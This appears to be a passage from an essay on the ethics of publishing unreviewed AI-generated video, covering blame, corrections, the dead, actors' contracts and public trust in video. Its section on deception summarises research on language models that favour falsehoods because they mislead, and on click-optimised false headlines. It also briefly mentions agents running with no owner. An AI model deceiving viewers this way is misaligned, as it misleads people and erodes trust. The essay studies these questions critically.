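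One new account can't represent YouTube as a whole. YouTube had no viewing history to base its feed on, and long-standing users may see much less AI video, or much more if they watch it. The figures also date from October 2025, before the closures of 2026 and the release of several newer generators. Kapwing identified AI clips by eye, so it could have missed the most realistic ones.

Neither test measured full automation. A person may have checked some of the 104 videos, and a re-cut documentary that nobody reviewed might not look AI-generated. YouTube could produce a far better estimate by drawing a random sample of views, asking the uploaders how they made the videos and checking the answers against production logs. Outsiders can't do that without YouTube's cooperation.

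### Takedown and correction

Once a defective video is public, the person harmed usually has to find it and complain. The law sets deadlines for removing some material, such as intimate images, but whether an ordinary factual error gets fixed depends on the operator. Amazon withdrew its *Fallout* recap within days because fans knew whom to tell and the company had a reputation to protect. Many automated channels don't publish a working contact address.

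Correcting a video is harder than correcting an article. YouTube lets creators trim or blur a published video but not replace the file, so a corrected version starts without the original's comments and views. People who saw the mistake may never see the correction. An operator can at least take down the faulty version, publish the new one and explain the change in a post to subscribers.

An automated pipeline can repeat the same mistake in many videos. If its library has the wrong man's photograph filed under the plumber's name, deleting one video won't keep the photograph out of the next one. The operator has to correct the library entry and then find every published video that used the photograph. That search takes minutes if the production logs are good, but otherwise somebody has to watch the whole back catalog.

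## Is unreviewed video production wrong even where it is lawful?

Publishing a video that nobody has watched is wrong if the operator could foresee that it might seriously mislead or hurt people and could reasonably have checked it. Some such videos are lawful. In the United States, for example, an operator can usually publish a video of an invented battle, or a false story about someone who has died, without owing anyone damages. Other unreviewed videos are harmless. An hour of drifting colored shapes doesn't portray anyone or make any claims, so a reviewer would have little to catch.

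### Can anyone fairly blame the operator?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it can be unfair to blame anyone for harm that a learning machine causes. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. A machine that keeps learning while it works changes its behavior in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict. One of his examples is an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor.

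An automated pipeline is unpredictable too. The operator of the true-crime channel didn't know that the script would call the plumber a murderer. But the elevator acts on its decisions at once, whereas a finished video harms nobody until the pipeline publishes it, so the operator could have had someone watch it first.

Matthias considers a similar reply in a note about software that diagnoses lung cancer. He says no expert can verify each diagnosis because the software is meant for places without one. He also accepts that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons. An operator whose videos cost more to review than to make might use this excuse. But a remote clinic that gives up its software may have no other way to diagnose cancer, while a true-crime channel can publish fewer videos or review only those that accuse someone.

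Lack of control may not excuse the operator. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk of a seizure, drives anyway, and has one that causes them to injure a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car during the seizure but is still responsible for taking the risk. Similarly, an operator can't predict which script will contain a false accusation, but should know that language models sometimes invent them. The chapter accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

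*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes what Holly Smith calls a "benighting act", which leaves a person unaware that something they do later is wrong. Choosing to switch off script review is a good example.

Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is blameworthy. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) contrasts volitionism, which blames people only if they knew they should find out more, with attributionism, which blames them if their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. An operator who reads a warning about false accusations and then turns off the checks is to blame on both views. A teenager who copies a pipeline from a tutorial and never thinks about errors has an excuse under volitionism, though perhaps not under attributionism, but only until somebody sends a complaint.

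Even a blameless operator may owe the plumber an answer. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, discusses a truck driver who kills a child through pure bad luck, and for whom it would still be callous to leave without a word. Kiener argues that people who cause a kind of harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it by explaining what happened and acknowledging their part. He thinks that several people often owe such an answer when AI causes harm, so the problem is too many responsible people rather than none. On this view, running a channel with no contact address is wrong in itself, because the plumber has nobody to ask.

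Watching a video before publishing it doesn't necessarily make an operator meaningfully responsible for it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people using AI agents to write software, concludes that a final approval step isn't enough if users lack the understanding to judge the work. An operator with no medical knowledge who watches a video about vaccines and clicks "publish" is in much the same position.

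A pipeline could keep running for years after its operator died, paid for by the channel's advertising revenue, with no one responsible for its videos. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns about AI agents that go on working with no identifiable owner. Platforms could prevent this by requiring a person to confirm every few months that they still run the account.

Some philosophers doubt that every responsibility gap is bad. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that letting machines make tragic choices can spare people a psychological burden. The argument might apply to deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator, but not to deciding whether to watch a video before publishing it, which isn't a tragic choice.

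### Deception without a deceiver

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the standard philosophical view that deception requires intent. On this view, a falsehood that no person noticed misleads viewers without deceiving them.

AI researchers sometimes define deception without intent, because they don't know whether language models have intentions. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows its approach from research on animals. Birds avoid hoverflies because they look like wasps, although the flies don't intend to fool them. The paper counts a misrepresentation as deception if it can change what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. It treats a model's ordinary factual errors separately.

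Two channels may publish the same false headline, "Port destroyed", for different reasons. On one, the language model made a mistake. On the other, software tests many headlines and keeps whichever gets the most clicks, and this one won because viewers believed it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a model that repeats a misconception and one that favors a falsehood because it will mislead. If the headline would not have won had viewers known it was false, the channel profits from deceiving them even though nobody decided to, and the operator is responsible for selecting headlines by clicks without checking why viewers clicked.

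An operator can also wrong viewers through carelessness. A pharmacist who carelessly mislabels a bottle wrongs the patient without deceiving them. An operator who presents a video as news or history invites people to rely on it, and so owes them reasonable care. This account seems the most useful for unreviewed video because no one has to prove what the operator or the software intended.

It also needs limits, since almost every long video contains some mistake. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing chatbots, covers misrepresentations that matter, including omissions that leave a false overall impression, but excludes trivial errors and clearly signaled fiction. By that standard, leaving out that the police had released the plumber would matter, while getting a king's age wrong by a year rarely would.

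An operator could tell viewers plainly that nobody had checked the video. That would be fairer to them, because they could decide how far to trust it. The disclosure would do much less for the plumber, whose neighbors might believe the accusation anyway.

### The dead, and victims of crime

Unlike the plumber, a murder victim can't object to a video about them. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't harm us because we no longer exist when it comes, and the same reasoning suggests that a video can't harm the dead. Yet people care what others will say about them after they die, and most of us would think it wrong to break a promise made to a friend who has since died. Even if the dead can't be harmed, a video can hurt their living relatives.

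In May 2025 an Arizona court watched an AI-generated video of Christopher Pelkey at the sentencing of the man who had killed him in a road-rage shooting. Pelkey's sister had written the script, in which he forgave the man, although she said she hadn't forgiven him herself. She may have been wrong about what her brother would have said, but she knew him well, the video disclosed that it was AI-generated, and she took responsibility for every line.

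Two years earlier, TikTok accounts had posted AI videos in which murdered children described their deaths. One of the children was James Bulger, a British two-year-old killed in 1993. An automated pipeline could make such a video from a request for "emotional true crime in the first person", without its operator choosing the victim.

Actors have some protection against this kind of use. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, won terms in 2023 that require informed consent and payment for digital replicas of its members, living or dead. Most crime victims have no union to negotiate such terms for them, and their families often learn about a video only after it spreads.

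Requiring a family's consent for every video about a dead person would go too far, because relatives could suppress accurate history. An abuser's children, for example, might want to hide what he did. A reasonable rule would let anyone report what happened, but require the family's agreement before anyone makes a realistic replica of a recent victim speak or re-enact the crime. Consent matters less as the people who knew the victim die, though an invented confession can still slander someone who died centuries ago.

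### Jobs, pay and training

Automated video may also harm people who never appear in it, by taking work from writers, actors and editors. The evidence on jobs is thin. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on the job site Upwork after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Those in the occupations most exposed to it got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. The study covers early text tools, so current video tools could have a much larger or quite different effect. The Writers Guild of America says in its summary of its 2026 contract that a contraction in the industry has reduced the number of jobs, but it doesn't attribute the contraction to AI.

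The writers' contract runs until May 2030 and keeps the protections the guild won after its 2023 strike. Studios can't credit software as a writer or require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if material they give them came from AI. The new contract adds that a studio must notify the guild if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including payment, but can't veto it.

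SAG-AFTRA's new contract, which runs until June 2030, covers the replacement of actors in more detail. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), studios agreed that they don't intend to put a wholly synthetic actor in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". Before using one, they must notify the union and bargain with it, and an arbitrator can award damages above what a human actor would have earned. From July 2027, new productions will also need an actor's consent before using a replica to dub their performance into another language.

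TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", though a producer must show that a synthetic actor improves on both a human performance and a digital replica of a real actor. The union had been expected to seek a payment, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated performer Tilly Norwood, for every synthetic actor. Studio sources called this unacceptable because their use of such actors was still hypothetical. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the cost and delay of bargaining to discourage studios from using synthetic actors anyway.

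These terms do little about the cheapest automated video. They bind only companies that have signed them, and YouTube operators normally haven't. *One Sentence, One Drama* was built for short dramas, and even for studios, the actors' contract leaves pay for short vertical dramas open to negotiation. The union can ask for talks about new terms if member companies start making these vertical dramas on more than an experimental basis.

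Many artists also object that AI companies trained on their work without paying them and now sell a substitute for it. A student who learns from an illustrator can't produce thousands of pictures a day for everyone who might have hired that illustrator, so the comparison with human artists, who also learn from one another, is weak. The objection is strongest when a company took the work without permission and its product competes directly with the artists who made the work.

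Licensing would solve only part of the problem. A studio that owns a film can sell training rights and keep the money, while the actors in it lose work to the resulting model. To treat the performers fairly, the studio would have to give them a share, which the new contracts let unions ask for but don't guarantee.

These objections apply to automation in general. Human review would do almost nothing to answer them, because an operator who carefully reviews every synthetic narration has still not hired a narrator.

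### The shared supply of reliable video

Everyone, including operators, benefits when people can usually trust video. An operator who publishes a false video slightly damages that trust for many people but suffers almost none of the harm.

Suppose each serious falsehood costs every viewer one cent, in wasted time or misplaced doubt about the next genuine video. If a fraction *p* of videos contain one and *n* people watch each video, the average cost to viewers is $0.01 × *p* × *n* per video. If one video in 50 contains a serious falsehood, the average cost reaches $2.50 at 12,500 viewers, the same as paying someone to watch a ten-minute video. At 100,000 viewers, it is $20.

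The one-cent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every falsehood. But it shows why an operator can save money by skipping a review worth far more to viewers than it costs. It also suggests that an operator with few reviewers should limit a video's distribution until a reviewer has watched it. Limiting distribution wouldn't be enough for a video that accuses someone of murder, because a hundred views can ruin that person's life.

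An operator might reply that one careful channel won't save public trust while thousands of others publish whatever they like. That is a good reason for a common rule, since careful operators would otherwise lose business to careless ones, but it hardly excuses a false video, because the people who believed it were misled whatever other channels did.

Human-made media damages trust too. In 2024 the BBC program *Panorama* joined two parts of a Donald Trump speech, spoken about 50 minutes apart, which gave the impression that he had directly called for violence. The program's editors didn't prevent this, so human review doesn't guarantee accuracy, but in this case viewers knew who was responsible. A year later the BBC apologized, and its director-general and head of news resigned. An automated channel with good sources may well be more accurate than a human commentator who doesn't care about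 the truth, and holding only the automated channel to a high standard would be unfair.

### What automation offers

Cheap video production lets people make films they could not otherwise afford. A student could make a ten-minute drama for less than $300. AI presenters can also protect people who would be in danger if they appeared on camera. In 2024 Venezuelan journalists used two of them, called El Pana and La Chama, to read the news while the government was arresting reporters.

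Neither benefit depends on skipping human review. The student will watch her own film, and the Venezuelan journalists wanted to publish reliable news. Nath and colleagues argue that automated editing systems should help human editors explore ideas while leaving the editors in control of the result.

The case for unreviewed video is stronger in translation and education. Suppose a charity wants to translate 500 health videos into 40 languages. That makes 20,000 videos, and the charity may not know anyone who speaks some of the languages. An imperfect translation of a lesson on washing hands is probably better than none. But one wrong number in a video about how much medicine to give a baby could be fatal, so the charity should wait to release that translation until it finds a reviewer.

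### Videos that need no human review

Abstract animation usually doesn't need human review, but it can still cause harm. In 1997, flashing lights in an episode of *Pokémon* sent more than 600 Japanese children to hospital, many with seizures. Software can measure the flashes in a video and reject it if they exceed a safe limit. An operator who runs that test and uses properly licensed music could reasonably publish abstract animation without watching it.

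The same is true of a loop of generated waves or rain, if the operator labels it honestly. A fantasy cartoon won't fool anyone, but a scene that goes wrong could still terrify a small child, so someone should review cartoons made for young children.

It is safer for operators to judge the need for review by what their pipeline can produce than by genre, because a "relaxing history" channel can defame a living person as easily as a news channel can. If the pipeline can produce videos that name real people, show realistic events or give advice that viewers might follow, somebody should at least review those videos.
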